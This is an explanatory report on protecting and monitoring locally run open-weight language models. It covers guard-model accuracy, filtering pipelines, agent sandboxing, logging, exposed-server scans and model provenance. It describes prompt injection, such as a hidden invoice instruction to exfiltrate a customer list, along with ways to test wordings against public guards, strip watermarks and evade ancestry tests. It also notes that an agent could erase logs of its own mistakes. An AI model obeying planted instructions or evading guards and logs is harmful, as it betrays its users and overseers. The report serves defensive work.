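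Young also wrote 145 new prompts, most of them harmful requests presented as ordinary professional work. Qwen3Guard 8B's accuracy fell from 91.0 per cent on published prompts to 33.8 per cent on the new ones, and Granite Guardian 3.3's fell from 84.8 to 46.9 per cent. The guards may have seen the published prompts, or very similar ones, in training, but the drop doesn't prove this because the new prompts were also meant to be difficult. Published scores probably overstate how well a guard will work against a user who is trying to get past it.

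Guards also differ in what they look for. ShieldGemma covers only sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. NVIDIA's guard accepts categories written by the host. According to IBM, Granite Guardian accepts custom criteria in addition to its built-in ones, which include profanity and attempts to get round refusals. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard has no default policy, as *AprielGuard* (2025) notes, so the host must write one. This suits an organisation with unusual rules, but a vague policy will produce poor results. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, gpt-oss-safeguard was the best at naming the category of a harmful request, with an F1 score of 62, compared with 27 for NVIDIA's guard. Naming the category correctly matters if the program sends different categories to different people.

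Alibaba says Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, and Meta lists eight languages for Llama Guard 3. Google's ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian were developed mainly for English. Wu and colleagues tested only English and Chinese, so their scores are little help to someone hosting a model for users who write in Portuguese or Arabic.

IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* also reports that its Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places on GuardBench, a comparison by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Newer versions are not necessarily better at detecting harm, though. According to Ollama's download page, version 4.1, released in April 2026, scores slightly lower than version 3.3 on general safety (an F1 of 0.79 compared with 0.81), but it is much better at checking whether text meets several conditions at once.

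A host can't save memory by prompting a small general-purpose model to act as the guard. Oblakov and colleagues gave the ordinary Qwen3-0.6B instructions to act as a guard, and it missed 87 per cent of harmful requests in an English test and 93 per cent in a Russian one. After they trained the same model as a guard, it missed 21 per cent in English and 11 per cent in Russian.

Qwen3Guard 0.6B or 4B is a reasonable first choice for a host with an ordinary computer. Granite Guardian 3.3 is worth trying if the host needs to set its own criteria and has enough memory. The host should test the candidates on a few hundred of its own requests, including harmless ones that mention sensitive subjects, rather than rely on published scores alone.

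### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate guard produces mostly false alarms if harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and the guard catches 90 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless ones. For 100,000 requests, this gives:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
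| Total | 2,088 | 97,912 | 100,000 |

Only 4.3 per cent of the flagged requests are harmful (90 ÷ 2,088). If the program blocks everything the guard flags, it will block 22 harmless requests for each harmful one. If a person spends one minute reviewing each flag, the review takes about 35 hours, and ten harmful requests still get through.

Benchmark scores hide this problem. In the test by Wu and colleagues, 57 per cent of the requests were unsafe. The guard in the example would have an F1 score of about 94 on that mixture, but only 8 if 1 request in 1,000 were unsafe.

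Real guards often make more mistakes than the one in the example. Across the 35 guards that Oblakov and colleagues compared, the median guard flagged 22.7 per cent of harmless items and missed 22.2 per cent of harmful ones. At those rates, 100,000 requests would produce 78 true alarms and about 22,700 false ones. Ordinary users would probably see fewer false alarms, because safety benchmarks contain many harmless items that resemble harmful ones. *Exstill* (2026), which presents a competing guard, also reports false alarm rates of 17.8 to 29.2 per cent for gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard.

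False alarm rates also vary greatly with the text. The guard that Oblakov and colleagues built flagged 1.6 per cent of ordinary harmless requests in Russian, but 40 of 71 harmless answers in a test set they held back until the guard was finished, mostly replies in role-play conversations. A host therefore needs to measure false alarms on its own traffic.

Many guards calculate a score between 0 and 1 and flag anything above a threshold, often 0.5. The host can raise or lower it. If p is the probability that a request is harmful, flagging it is worthwhile when

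p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the host should flag anything with a probability above 1 ÷ 51, or about 2 per cent. However, the guard's score isn't that probability, because harmful requests are far more common in its training data than in real use. The host can correct for the difference:

real odds = odds given by the score × (odds of harm in real use ÷ odds of harm in the training data).

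Suppose half the guard's training examples were harmful, and it gives a request a score of 0.9, which means odds of 9 to 1 that the request is harmful. If only 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful in actual use, the odds are 9 × (1 ÷ 999), or a probability of about 0.9 per cent. A request would need a score of about 0.95 to have a 2 per cent chance of being harmful. This assumes that the guard's scores were accurate probabilities for its training data, which is only roughly true at best.

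The guard is more useful if the program sets a different threshold for each action. Adding a helpline number to an answer does almost no harm, so the program can do that at a low score. Blocking the answer should require a higher score. People should review only the categories in which a miss would be serious.

A second guard can recheck what the first one flagged, but guards trained on similar data tend to be wrong about the same requests. If the second guard also catches 90 per cent of harmful requests and clears 80 per cent of the false alarms, 81 true alarms and about 400 false ones remain, so 17 per cent of the flags are now correct. If the two guards' mistakes were unrelated, the second would clear 98 per cent of the false alarms, and two-thirds of the remaining flags would be correct.

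The share of flags that are correct depends as much on the proportion of harmful requests as on the guard. A public chat window that attracts people who want to test its limits might receive 1 harmful request in 100. About 31 per cent of the example guard's flags would then be correct, up from 4.3 per cent.

### Small devices and SAFESHIELD

The guard shares the computer's memory with the main model. Oblakov and colleagues' 0.6-billion-parameter guard needed about 2 GB in total to process 2,048 tokens. It therefore fits beside an 8-billion-parameter model on a laptop with 16 GB of memory, whereas an 8-billion-parameter guard at 16 bits would not.

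Speed is harder to predict, because most published delays were measured on expensive hardware. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma took more than 57 milliseconds per input on an H100, a data-centre processor. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a much smaller Meta model that looks for attempts to trick the main model, took about 9 milliseconds on the same hardware and used 1 to 2 GB of memory. Phones are far slower. In 2024, Meta compressed the 1B version of Llama Guard 3 to 440 MB and reported that it took up to 2.5 seconds to begin its reply on an ordinary Android phone.

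Special chips for AI, which many new laptops have, can reduce the delay. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) describes a guard that runs on such a chip in about 22 milliseconds. It missed 6 of 369 violations and wrongly flagged 1 of 238 harmless inputs. These results are self-reported and come from the kind of data the guard was designed for. With only 238 harmless inputs tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be 2 per cent, the rate that produced 1,998 false alarms in the earlier example.

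Compression can make a guard model slower and less able to detect threats. In the Llama comparison, an 8-bit copy of Llama Guard 3 8B took 0.42 seconds per prompt and detected 28 per cent of threats, while the uncompressed version took 0.17 seconds and detected 33 per cent. Hosts should test a compressed guard as they would a compressed main model.

Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026), in *SAFESHIELD*, built a complete filtering system for small local models. They used existing kinds of filter and studied how to combine them. The program makes four decisions:

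1. **Admission.** Fixed patterns admit some common harmless requests and reject some known harmful ones. Llama Prompt Guard 2 checks the rest. A request that matches a harmless pattern skips the other checks, so one careless pattern could let harmful requests in.
2. **Routing.** The program compares the request with stored examples to work out what the user wants. A request that suggests self-harm, for instance, can add special instructions for the main model.
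3. **Evidence.** The program searches the host's documents and passes relevant extracts to the main model if the match is good enough.
4. **Release.** The program screens the answer for harmful content, generates several other versions to see whether they agree, and asks the main model whether the extracts support what it wrote. It then releases or blocks the answer.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system with Qwen3-4B. The table shows how often 400 harmful requests from a public collection succeeded when the researchers removed parts of the system.

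| Configuration | Harmful requests that succeeded | Average time per request |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.25% | 0.3 seconds |
| Without the output check | 0.25% | 0.3 seconds |
| Without the input check | 6.75% | 4.0 seconds |
| Without either check | 16.5% | 2.4 seconds |
| Main model alone | 15.75% | 2.5 seconds |

The input check did nearly all of the filtering here. The complete system was faster than the model alone only because this check rejected most of these requests before the model started generating a response. A harmless request has to go through every stage. In one logged example, asking for the capital of France took 0.9 seconds.

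SAFESHIELD also blocked many harmless requests. On a balanced set of 400 requests, it stopped 88 per cent of the harmful ones and allowed 89.5 per cent of the harmless ones. Qwen3-4B alone stopped 69 per cent and allowed 98.5 per cent. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, then in every 100,000 requests SAFESHIELD would stop 19 more harmful ones than the model alone, but also about 9,000 more harmless ones. A school might accept that many wrongly blocked requests, but most offices wouldn't.

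The most useful finding for other hosts is that even the right filters can give poor protection if the stages are not properly connected. When the input check still recorded its rejections but no longer stopped the request, the share of harmful requests intercepted fell from 81.5 to 54 per cent. When the release check was not given the extracts that the model had used, its accuracy fell from 96 to 69.5 per cent, mainly because it blocked good answers.

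The system correctly handled 83 per cent of a broader set of 600 cases that Zhou and colleagues put together. It did best on questions likely to produce invented facts (97 per cent) and worst on answers that required a moral judgement, such as comparisons between ethnic groups (70 per cent). They used one main model throughout. The system treats each request separately, so it can't detect a harmful request spread over several messages.

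### Models built into the operating system

Apple and Google put language models into their operating systems and keep more control over them than the developer of a downloadable model has. The model runs on the user's device, but apps can reach it only through the company's software.

Apple opened its built-in model to other companies' apps in 2025 through a programming interface called the Foundation Models framework. Apple's developer documentation describes guardrails that check both the request and the answer. If either fails the check, the app receives an error. An app that works on text supplied by the user, for example to summarise a news report about a murder, can choose a more permissive setting. App makers can also train an adapter, a small add-on that changes the model's behaviour. They need Apple's permission to distribute it, and each adapter works with only one version of the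 model. Apple's terms prohibit certain uses, and the company can change the model in a system update.

On Android, Google's Gemini Nano runs inside a system service called AICore. Google documents checks that return an error when a request or answer breaks its policy. AICore has no direct internet connection and, according to Google, keeps no record of a request or its answer after processing. Google can update the model through AICore.

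These arrangements preserve several of the safeguards that a downloaded model loses. The user keeps the privacy of local processing, while the vendor supplies the filters and can repair a faulty model on millions of devices. However, users and most researchers can't freely inspect, replace or retrain the model. The safeguards also cover only the vendor's own model, and a user who dislikes it can usually run an open-weight model on the same computer.

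### Agents that open files and run commands

An agent is a program that lets a model take actions, such as opening files, running commands or sending messages. A chat model's wrong answer has no effect until someone acts on it, but an agent can delete a folder before anyone reads its output.

Agents are also exposed to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in a document, web page or email. The model receives the user's instructions and the document as one stream of text, and it may follow instructions from either. For example, a company's agent might open an invoice containing a hidden instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. The user has done nothing wrong, and the model may not have received any request that looks harmful.

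No model reliably resists planted instructions. On InjecAgent, a 2024 test with 1,054 cases, an agent built on GPT-4 carried them out 24 per cent of the time. Small models can look safer in such tests than they are. On AgentDojo, also from 2024, more capable models were often easier to hijack, partly because weak models failed to complete the attacker's task. A small model that obeys a planted instruction but makes a mistake is still vulnerable, and the same attack may succeed after the host upgrades to a better model.

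Guard models offer only partial protection. Oblakov and colleagues tested several on 4,417 English injection attempts. Llama Guard 4 caught 66 per cent, Qwen3Guard 73 to 83 per cent depending on its size, and NVIDIA's guard 85 per cent. These tests put the attack in the message that the guard checked. If an agent opens a document without passing it to the guard, the guard cannot catch an attack in it. If a guard misses 15 per cent of attacks, an attacker who sends ten different documents has about an 80 per cent chance of getting at least one past it (1 − 0.85¹⁰).

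The host should therefore assume that the model will sometimes follow the wrong instructions, and should limit the damage the model can do. The operating system or the agent program has to enforce these limits, because an instruction not to delete files is only more text, which the model may ignore.

- **Files.** Give the agent access to one working folder, without permission to write unless it needs to. Keep backups that it can't reach.
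- **Isolation.** Run the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, with no saved passwords. A container, which separates programs but shares the core of the operating system, is lighter and gives weaker protection.
- **Network.** Block connections by default and allow only the addresses that the task requires.
- **Commands.** List the permitted commands. A list of forbidden ones will always miss something.
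- **Confirmation.** Ask the user before the agent deletes, sends, buys or installs anything. Show the exact command or message, because a hijacked model could write a misleading summary of it.

Data theft by prompt injection usually requires private data, text from an untrusted source and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these stops most such attacks. An agent that summarises a hospital's records can run without a network connection, and one that searches the web can run on a machine with no patient files.

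These limits make agents less useful. A coding agent that has to ask before each command saves little time, and a user who gets a hundred requests a day will soon approve them without reading, as with false alarms. It's better to let the agent work freely on a copy of the files and ask once, when it wants to change the originals. The user can then inspect all the changes together and discard them if something went wrong.

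### Limits of filters on a single machine

An adversarial host can switch all these measures off. Even when the host is cooperative, a user who knows which public guard it uses can download the same guard and try thousands of wordings at home without triggering an alarm. Oblakov and colleagues did not test their guard against attackers who adapt to it, so its scores are weak evidence of how well it would resist such a user. A host can make this preparation less useful by training the guard further on its own examples or by keeping the choice of guard private, but neither will stop a patient attacker for long.

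A local filter also checks only the requests on its own machine. Suppose a new way of getting round a popular model's refusals spreads online, and 500 people try it in one day. A provider hosting the model could notice 500 similar requests and block the method for everyone by the evening. If each person tries it on their own machine, each filter receives one odd request and has no others to compare it with. Local filters can also miss a dangerous project that someone divides among several computers, because no single machine receives enough of it to raise an alarm.

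## Monitoring models that no provider can see

When someone runs a model on their own machine, its developer gets no record of what they ask. An organisation that hosts a model on its own machine still needs to know whether its safeguards work and whether its users are misusing the model. It can record almost everything that passes through the machine, so it mainly has to decide what to keep. Researchers and authorities want to know how people use local models in general, but they have to rely on indirect evidence such as download counts.

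### What a provider sees that a host does not

Providers of hosted models employ security and fraud teams and can close the accounts of people who break their rules. According to *Silent Brothers*, a 2026 study by SentinelLABS, a security company's research team, providers have reported criminal and state-sponsored groups using their services for spam, phishing, disinformation and break-ins. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* mentions a revelation in September 2026 that people had used Claude, Anthropic's hosted model, in ways that could support work on biological weapons. In such a case, the provider has the requests, so it can search for similar ones from other accounts and close every account involved. If the same people had used a local model, the only record would have been on their own machines.

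A company hosting a model for few users also can't expect to discover new kinds of misuse from its own logs. If one account in 100,000 tries a new kind of misuse, a provider with 10 million accounts has about 100 examples to learn from, while a company with 200 users has a 0.2 per cent chance of having even one. The company can still use its logs to check whether its safeguards still work and to find out what happened after something goes wrong.

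### What to log and how long to keep it

The periods in the table are a reasonable starting point for a small organisation, such as a clinic, but the law may require others.

| Record | Purpose | Keep for |
|---|---|---|
| Time, account, and length of request and answer | Notice a stolen password or unusual use | 12 months |
| The guard model's label, and whether the program blocked the text | Notice that a filter has stopped working | 12 months |
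| Hash of the model file, software version and settings | Establish which model gave an answer | 12 months |
| Network connections to and from the machine | Investigate a break-in | 12 months |
| Files an agent opened and commands it ran | Reconstruct and undo its actions | 90 days |
| Full text of flagged requests and answers | Let a person judge them | 30 days, or until a case closes |
| Full text of everything else | Rarely needed | Do not keep |

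A complete log takes up little storage. If staff send 1,000 requests a day and each exchange is 5 kilobytes, a year of text comes to about 1.8 gigabytes. The reason to keep less is privacy. Many organisations run a model locally so that confidential text stays in one place, and a complete log creates a second copy that someone could steal or misuse. In the European Union, data protection law also requires organisations to tell people what personal data they record and to keep it no longer than necessary.

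Deleting records too soon also makes break-ins harder to investigate, because hosts often learn of them late. NewMaxx (2026) describes a flaw in Ollama, a popular program for running local models, that let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, including other users' conversations. Ollama released a fix on 25 February, but its release notes didn't identify it as a security update, and the discoverers didn't describe the flaw publicly until 5 May. A host who first heard of it then would have needed at least ten weeks of connection records to check for earlier attacks.

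The person who reviews flagged requests shouldn't be the line manager of the people who wrote them. Staff who expect their manager to read their questions will switch to private accounts with online services, which is worse for privacy and safety. If the guard flags 2 per cent of 1,000 daily requests, a reviewer who spends a minute on each flagged request needs 20 minutes a day. The log should also record who has read the flagged text. It should be kept on a machine that the model's agents can't reach, because an agent that can edit the log can erase the record of its own mistakes.

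Reading a random sample of unflagged requests is a poor way to find out what the guard misses. In the earlier example, the guard caught 90 per cent of harmful requests, and the 10 it missed were among nearly 98,000 unflagged ones. A reviewer who read 300 of the unflagged requests would have about a 3 per cent chance of finding any of those 10. The host learns more by sending test requests to the system, and nobody has to read private messages.

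### Signs that something has failed

The host can also detect changes by sending the same test requests, ten harmful and ten harmless, every morning with the guard's settings fixed. If the labels change from one day to the next, someone has probably changed the guard, the prompt format or the software.

A lack of flags can also be a warning. A guard that normally flags 20 requests a day will almost never have a day with none. One that normally flags two a day will have none on about one day in seven by chance, but the chance of none over any given three days is only about 1 in 400. Other warning signs are a model file whose hash has changed, a log that stops, an account that sends hundreds of requests at night, and an agent that tries to contact an unfamiliar address.

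The host also needs to know if strangers can reach the model. Cisco, the network equipment company, recommends requiring a key or password, placing the server behind a firewall, limiting how often each user can send requests, and setting up an alert for when the server becomes reachable from the internet. It also suggests moving the server off its usual port, the numbered channel on which a program listens for connections. This gives little protection. Censys, a company that scans the whole internet, reported in *Ollama Drama* (2025) that over a quarter of the Ollama servers it found were on other ports.

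### Scans for exposed servers

Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on unless the user changes one setting. Some people change it and leave the server open to anyone. Researchers can find these servers, list the models on them and sometimes send the models a question.

In 2025, Cisco's researchers used Shodan, an existing index of devices on the internet, to find Ollama servers and asked each one a question whose answer could be checked automatically. Censys ran its own scan that September and asked the models what their purpose and instructions were. SentinelLABS and Censys then collected observations over 293 days for a joint study, which The Hacker News (2026) reported in January. NewMaxx also cites an estimate from Cyera, the security company that disclosed the memory flaw.

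| Study | Period | Servers found | Narrower count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | One search of an index | 1,139 | 214 ran a model that answered |
| Censys | One day | 21,100 | 10,600 without likely decoys, of which 1,500 answered |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days | 175,108 | 23,000 that kept reappearing |
| Cyera, reported by NewMaxx | May 2026 | About 300,000 | None given |

These figures don't show that the number of exposed servers grew from a thousand to 300,000 in under a year. The 175,108 includes every server that appeared at any time, and 36 per cent of those appeared only once. Home internet addresses often change, so one computer may also count as several servers. SentinelLABS recorded 7.23 million observations, or about 24,700 a day. If the scans recorded each server roughly once a day, they found about 24,700 servers daily, which is close to Censys' count for a single day.

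Honeypots, fake servers that security companies set up to study attackers, also inflate the counts. Censys suspected them because more than half of the hosts it found were on one Amazon network, and over 70 per cent of those offered at least 49 services. On the next largest network, no host offered more than 26. Removing every host with more than 45 services halved the total. SentinelLABS doesn't mention a similar correction.

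Scans are good evidence of what people install on exposed servers. SentinelLABS found that Llama was the most common model family, followed by Qwen2 and Gemma2, and that 72 per cent of the model formats it recorded used 4-bit compression. One format, Q4_K_M, was on 48 per cent of hosts. Safety researchers who want their tests to reflect actual use should therefore test 4-bit copies of a few popular models. Nearly half the hosts also advertised that their models could use tools, so a stranger who reaches one may be able to do more than generate text.

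Scans are much weaker evidence of misuse. SentinelLABS found at least 201 hosts, about 1 in 870, with standing instructions for the model to ignore its safeguards. There may be more, because many servers don't reveal their instructions. The count also doesn't show what anyone asked those models to do.

The exposed servers aren't a representative sample of local models either. A laptop that accepts no outside connections never appears in a scan, and a competent adversarial host will make sure theirs doesn't. About a third of the servers that SentinelLABS found were in the data centres of large cloud companies, so they weren't strictly local. Even when researchers find a dangerous server, they may not know whose it is. SentinelLABS couldn't classify the network type of 19 per cent of hosts. It adds that a cloud company can disconnect a customer's server, but there may be nobody with the authority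 to disconnect a machine in someone's home.

### Downloads and modified copies

Download counts are easy to get but hard to interpret. A company that starts a fresh virtual machine every hour and downloads a model each time adds about 720 downloads a month for one application, while a university that downloads the model once and copies it to 50 computers adds one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b alone had more than 3 million downloads a month, about 17 times the number of exposed servers of all kinds that SentinelLABS found in 293 days. This could be because most downloads never lead to regular use, or because scans miss most local models.

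Counts of modified models have similar problems. According to WXXI News, Hugging Face listed about 600 models in 2024 whose refusals had been removed by one popular method, and over 6,000 in May 2026. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) summarises an investigation by the news site Transformer that counted more than 6,500 in July. The July figure covers several tags, including "uncensored", so it can't be compared directly with the May figure.

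A tenfold increase is still strong evidence that making and sharing such copies has become easier, but it doesn't mean that ten times as many people use them. One person can upload the same altered model in six compressed sizes, and a program can produce new copies with hardly any human effort. The count also leaves out altered models with harmless names and those that people share privately.

The developer of one removal program told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total, The Irish Times reported. A few popular models probably account for most of the downloads. The developer has an interest in showing that his program is popular, and nobody appears to have checked his figures.

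A modified model isn't evidence of a crime. The same developer says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, and Alan Woodward, a security expert quoted by 何, accepts that such models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Other users may just want a model that will discuss a murder in a novel. Download counts don't measure how many people fall into each group.

### Reports of harm and traffic through services

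Reports from police, researchers and journalists give more direct evidence of harm, but they cover only the cases that someone noticed. WXXI News describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives, and a user of a cybercrime forum who recommended a removal program to someone planning scam calls. The chat room boast may be untrue, and the forum recommendation shows interest in the program but not that anyone used it in a scam.

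Whether investigators can link harm to an open-weight model depends on the kind of harm. Casper and colleagues cite research that found modified open-weight image models were the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Investigators can examine these images and the communities that exchange them. But a phishing email usually doesn't show whether a model wrote it, let alone which one, so having few police cases that involve local language models is weak evidence that such misuse is rare.

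Incident databases inherit these gaps and can also lead to double counting. OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) is an AI-written entry about a study by the European non-profit AI Forensics. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* covers the same study. Treating the entry and the article as separate evidence would count one investigation twice.

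That study also shows that researchers can learn much more from requests than from download counts, which don't show what people use a model for. AI Forensics placed a decoy image-editing tool on Spaces, a Hugging Face service where people can try models online. The decoy collected requests but produced no images. It received 1,081 requests in a week. Of these, 73 per cent were sexual, and 6.7 per cent of the sexual requests (about 53) targeted a minor.

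Services that run open-weight language models for customers could measure requests in a similar way, using real traffic instead of a decoy. They could report which models people use, how much, and what share of requests their filters flag. But these figures would cover only hosted use, and people with something to hide have the most reason to leave a service that keeps records. The AI Forensics result can't be applied to local language models for the same reason, and because people use image editors for different purposes. Collecting real requests also raises privacy problems, even if researchers publish only totals.

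### Watermarks

Researchers can also study how models spread by identifying the files. Developers can add hidden marks, called watermarks, for this purpose. Some watermarks slightly favour certain words as the model writes, so that software can later recognise the text. A local user can switch this off if it is done by the software running the model, so Casper and colleagues consider marks in the weights harder to remove. To mark the weights, a developer can train the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question, train it to favour the chosen words without help from the software, or add a faint pattern to the weights directly.

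A simplified example shows how the last method works. The developer picks n weights and a secret list of signs sᵢ, each +1 or −1, and shifts each weight by a tiny amount ε in the direction of its sign. To check a suspicious file with weights wᵢ, the developer calculates

score = (s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + … + sₙwₙ) ÷ (σ × √n),

where σ is the typical size of a weight. In an unmarked model, the positive and negative terms nearly cancel, and the score usually falls between −2 and 2. In a marked model, they add up to a score of about ε × √n ÷ σ. With a million weights and a shift of 1 per cent of their typical size, that is 10, which would practically never happen by chance.

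Compression to 4 bits adds errors of very roughly 10 per cent of a weight's typical size. These errors don't follow the secret pattern, so in this example the score falls only to about 9.95. Light fine-tuning has a similarly small effect. Averaging the marked model with one unmarked relative lowers the score much more, to 5, and averaging it with three lowers it to 2.5. An unmarked file reaches 2.5 about once in 160 checks, so a developer who searched a large download site for scores that high would get thousands of false matches.

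Watermarks in the model's text are more fragile. Casper and colleagues cite tests in which the watermarks became undetectable after quantisation, fine-tuning, merging or pruning (removing parts of a model). Distillation also removes a pattern in the weights, because it produces a new model with different weights. Many models on Hugging Face have gone through more than one of these changes, but no standard test measures how well watermarks survive several in a row.

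Few developers seem to be trying watermarks or other provenance methods. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of popular models from ten leading organisations and found no mention of them.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

An ancestry test needs no cooperation from the developer. Training begins with random weights, and fine-tuning leaves many traces of the parent model in place. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) uses these traces to test whether two models began from separate random weights.

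Each layer of a model contains thousands of units, and their order is arbitrary. If someone swaps two units together with all their connections, the model gives the same answers. Two models trained separately have no reason to have similar units in the same positions, whereas a fine-tuned copy usually keeps its parent's order. The test works like this:

1. Pair each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, choosing the pairs that give the best overall match.
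2. Measure how far the paired units are from having the same positions, with r = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (h × (h² − 1)). Here h is the number of units and d is the difference between the two positions in a pair. If every unit is in the same position, r is 1.
3. Calculate how often unrelated models would produce an r at least this high. This probability is the p-value.

Suppose each layer had five units, and the third and fourth had changed places. Then r = 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.9. An r at least this high would occur by chance about once in 24 tests. In layers with thousands of units, however, an r of 0.9 is overwhelming evidence of a shared origin.

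Zhu and colleagues tested every pairing of 21 models that share the design of Meta's Llama 2, 210 pairs in total, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. The test still recognised a model that had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this version by shuffling the units. Zhu and colleagues built a second test that puts the units back in matching order before comparing them. It also works on models of different designs, and it identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. It worked even when entire layers had been retrained from scratch. However, it gives no exact p-value, though its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread much as p-values would be.

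If a company offers a model only through an API, outsiders can't inspect the weights. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) compare answers to test whether one model (the child) was derived from another (the parent). They give both models the same short random prompts, chosen so that the next token is hard to guess, and count how often both produce the same token. Unrelated models sometimes agree, so the researchers also compare the suspected child with several unrelated models. If it agrees with its suspected parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest unrelated model on 480, chance is a very unlikely explanation. If the numbers are 500 and 480, the test is inconclusive.

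Nikolić and colleagues tested more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. Of the relationships they reported, 90 to 95 per cent were real, and they found 80 to 90 per cent of those that existed. They expect to miss more when someone has modified a model heavily, and they didn't test against people who deliberately disguise one. The rate of false matches is low enough for an organisation to use the test to choose which models to examine further, but too high to justify a lawsuit or a ban based on the test alone.

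If researchers find a fault in a popular model, a cooperative hosting company that runs 20 models from various sources can use ancestry tests to find out which of them probably inherited it. Tracing the ancestry of every model on a download site is harder, because so many comparisons produce false matches. Suppose a site compares 1,000 new uploads a day with 50 well-known parents. If it counts any p-value below 1 per cent as a match, the 50,000 comparisons will produce up to 500 false matches a day. If it requires a p-value below one in a million, there will be about one false match every 20 days. The site can set such a strict limit only with a test that gives exact p-values.

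Merging remains a problem for both kinds of test. Casper and colleagues say existing methods mostly assume a single parent model and can't reliably measure how much each of several parents contributed. The test of weights also doesn't detect distillation. Zhu and colleagues count a model trained on another model's answers as independent, though it may have learned the same dangerous behaviour.

### How download sites moderate models

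Hugging Face could in principle act on some of this information, because most people get their models there. A copy of its content policy on ConductAtlas prohibits material that is designed to damage or break into computer systems or that attempts to generate malicious code. The company can also remove models case by case when they raise new kinds of risk, but according to ConductAtlas, the policy doesn't define the criteria or process.

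In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive cyber operations. But 何 reports that other models by the same uploader stayed up, including a GLM-5.3 copy described as refusing only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. Another GLM-5.3 copy also stayed up, although its uploader claimed to have tested it successfully for producing ransomware and programs that record keystrokes. That copy seems to break Hugging Face's policy as clearly as the one that was removed.

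These cases suggest that Hugging Face responds more to a model's stated purpose, or to complaints, than to what the model can do. If so, an uploader can avoid removal by writing a more modest description. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* says that the company has removed some image models after journalists reported them but left many similar ones online. eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, says that the site scans models for malicious code. Scanning protects users from unsafe files, but it doesn't detect a model that will write malicious code on request.

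Models are hard to moderate partly because each is both a file and a general tool, as *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) points out. A moderator can watch a video to decide whether it breaks a rule, but has to run a model to find out what it does, and the same answer may help a security tester or a criminal. Testing 6,500 models with 300 prompts each, at five seconds a prompt, would take about 113 days on one machine or about one day on 113 machines, though the largest models would need much more computing power. A company of Hugging Face's size could afford that, but the results would show which models refuse prompts, and its policy doesn't require models to refuse.

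Taking models down also has limited reach. Slashdot's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users organised to copy such models to Hugging Face after the image-model site Civitai announced in 2025 that it would ban them. The developer of the removal program is also working to keep it available to the public in case sites such as Hugging Face take down altered language models, according to an NPR report carried by WXXI News. Moderation can still make such models harder for casual users to find, but people who have to search for copies on unfamiliar sites run a greater risk of downloading an unsafe file.

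Provenance methods could partly help a site enforce a removal. Comparing hashes would catch an exact copy of a banned file, but changing one weight would defeat the comparison. An ancestry test would still recognise the altered copy, but it would also flag every harmless model descended from GLM-5.3, because the test treats two models fine-tuned separately from the same parent as related. Someone would still have to test what each flagged model does.

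## Why most safety research concerns hosted models

Researchers have proposed safeguards for every stage of a local model's life, but the developers of the most popular open-weight models seldom report using them. For their 2026 survey, Casper and colleagues identified the organisations that had released general-purpose language models in 2025 and selected the ten with the most Hugging Face downloads as of 15 October that year. They read the documentation for each organisation's most downloaded model and for six image and video models, most of which earlier research had linked to deepfakes. The table shows how many of the models' documents mention each safeguard.

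| Safeguard | Ten language models | Six image and video models |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting or filtering training data for safety | 6 | 2 |
| Tampering evaluation | 1 | 0 |
| Tamper-resistant training | 0 | 0 |
| Staged release | 0 | 0 |
| Watermarks or other provenance methods | 0 | 0 |

Six developers mention training data, most of them briefly. Alibaba and Google give it one to three sentences in their reports on Qwen3 and Gemma 3. OpenAI, NVIDIA and Microsoft give it a paragraph each, and only IBM has a whole section. Some of the paragraphs describe later safety training rather than the filtering before pre-training that makes a model harder to tamper with. The only tampering evaluation is OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss.

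Casper and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gaps: developers don't use these safeguards, they use them but don't say so, or the safeguards aren't ready. The last reason is convincing for tamper-resistant training, which has failed in outside tests. But it doesn't explain the missing tampering evaluations, because a company that can train a language model can also fine-tune it on a few dozen harmful examples and test the result.

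The survey is also a year old, and Z.ai has since released GLM-5.3 in stages. The survey leaves out guard models, which at least five of the ten developers (Alibaba, Google, IBM, NVIDIA and OpenAI) publish. Developers therefore do more for cooperative hosts than the table shows.

### Research on open models and research for their users

Academic research is less one-sided than the developers' reports. Casper and colleagues, a group of 22 specialists, judge that there is limited research on safety tools specific to open-weight models, though they don't count papers or grants. They do cite more than two dozen papers on making safeguards resistant to tampering, but much of this work has not reached the developers.

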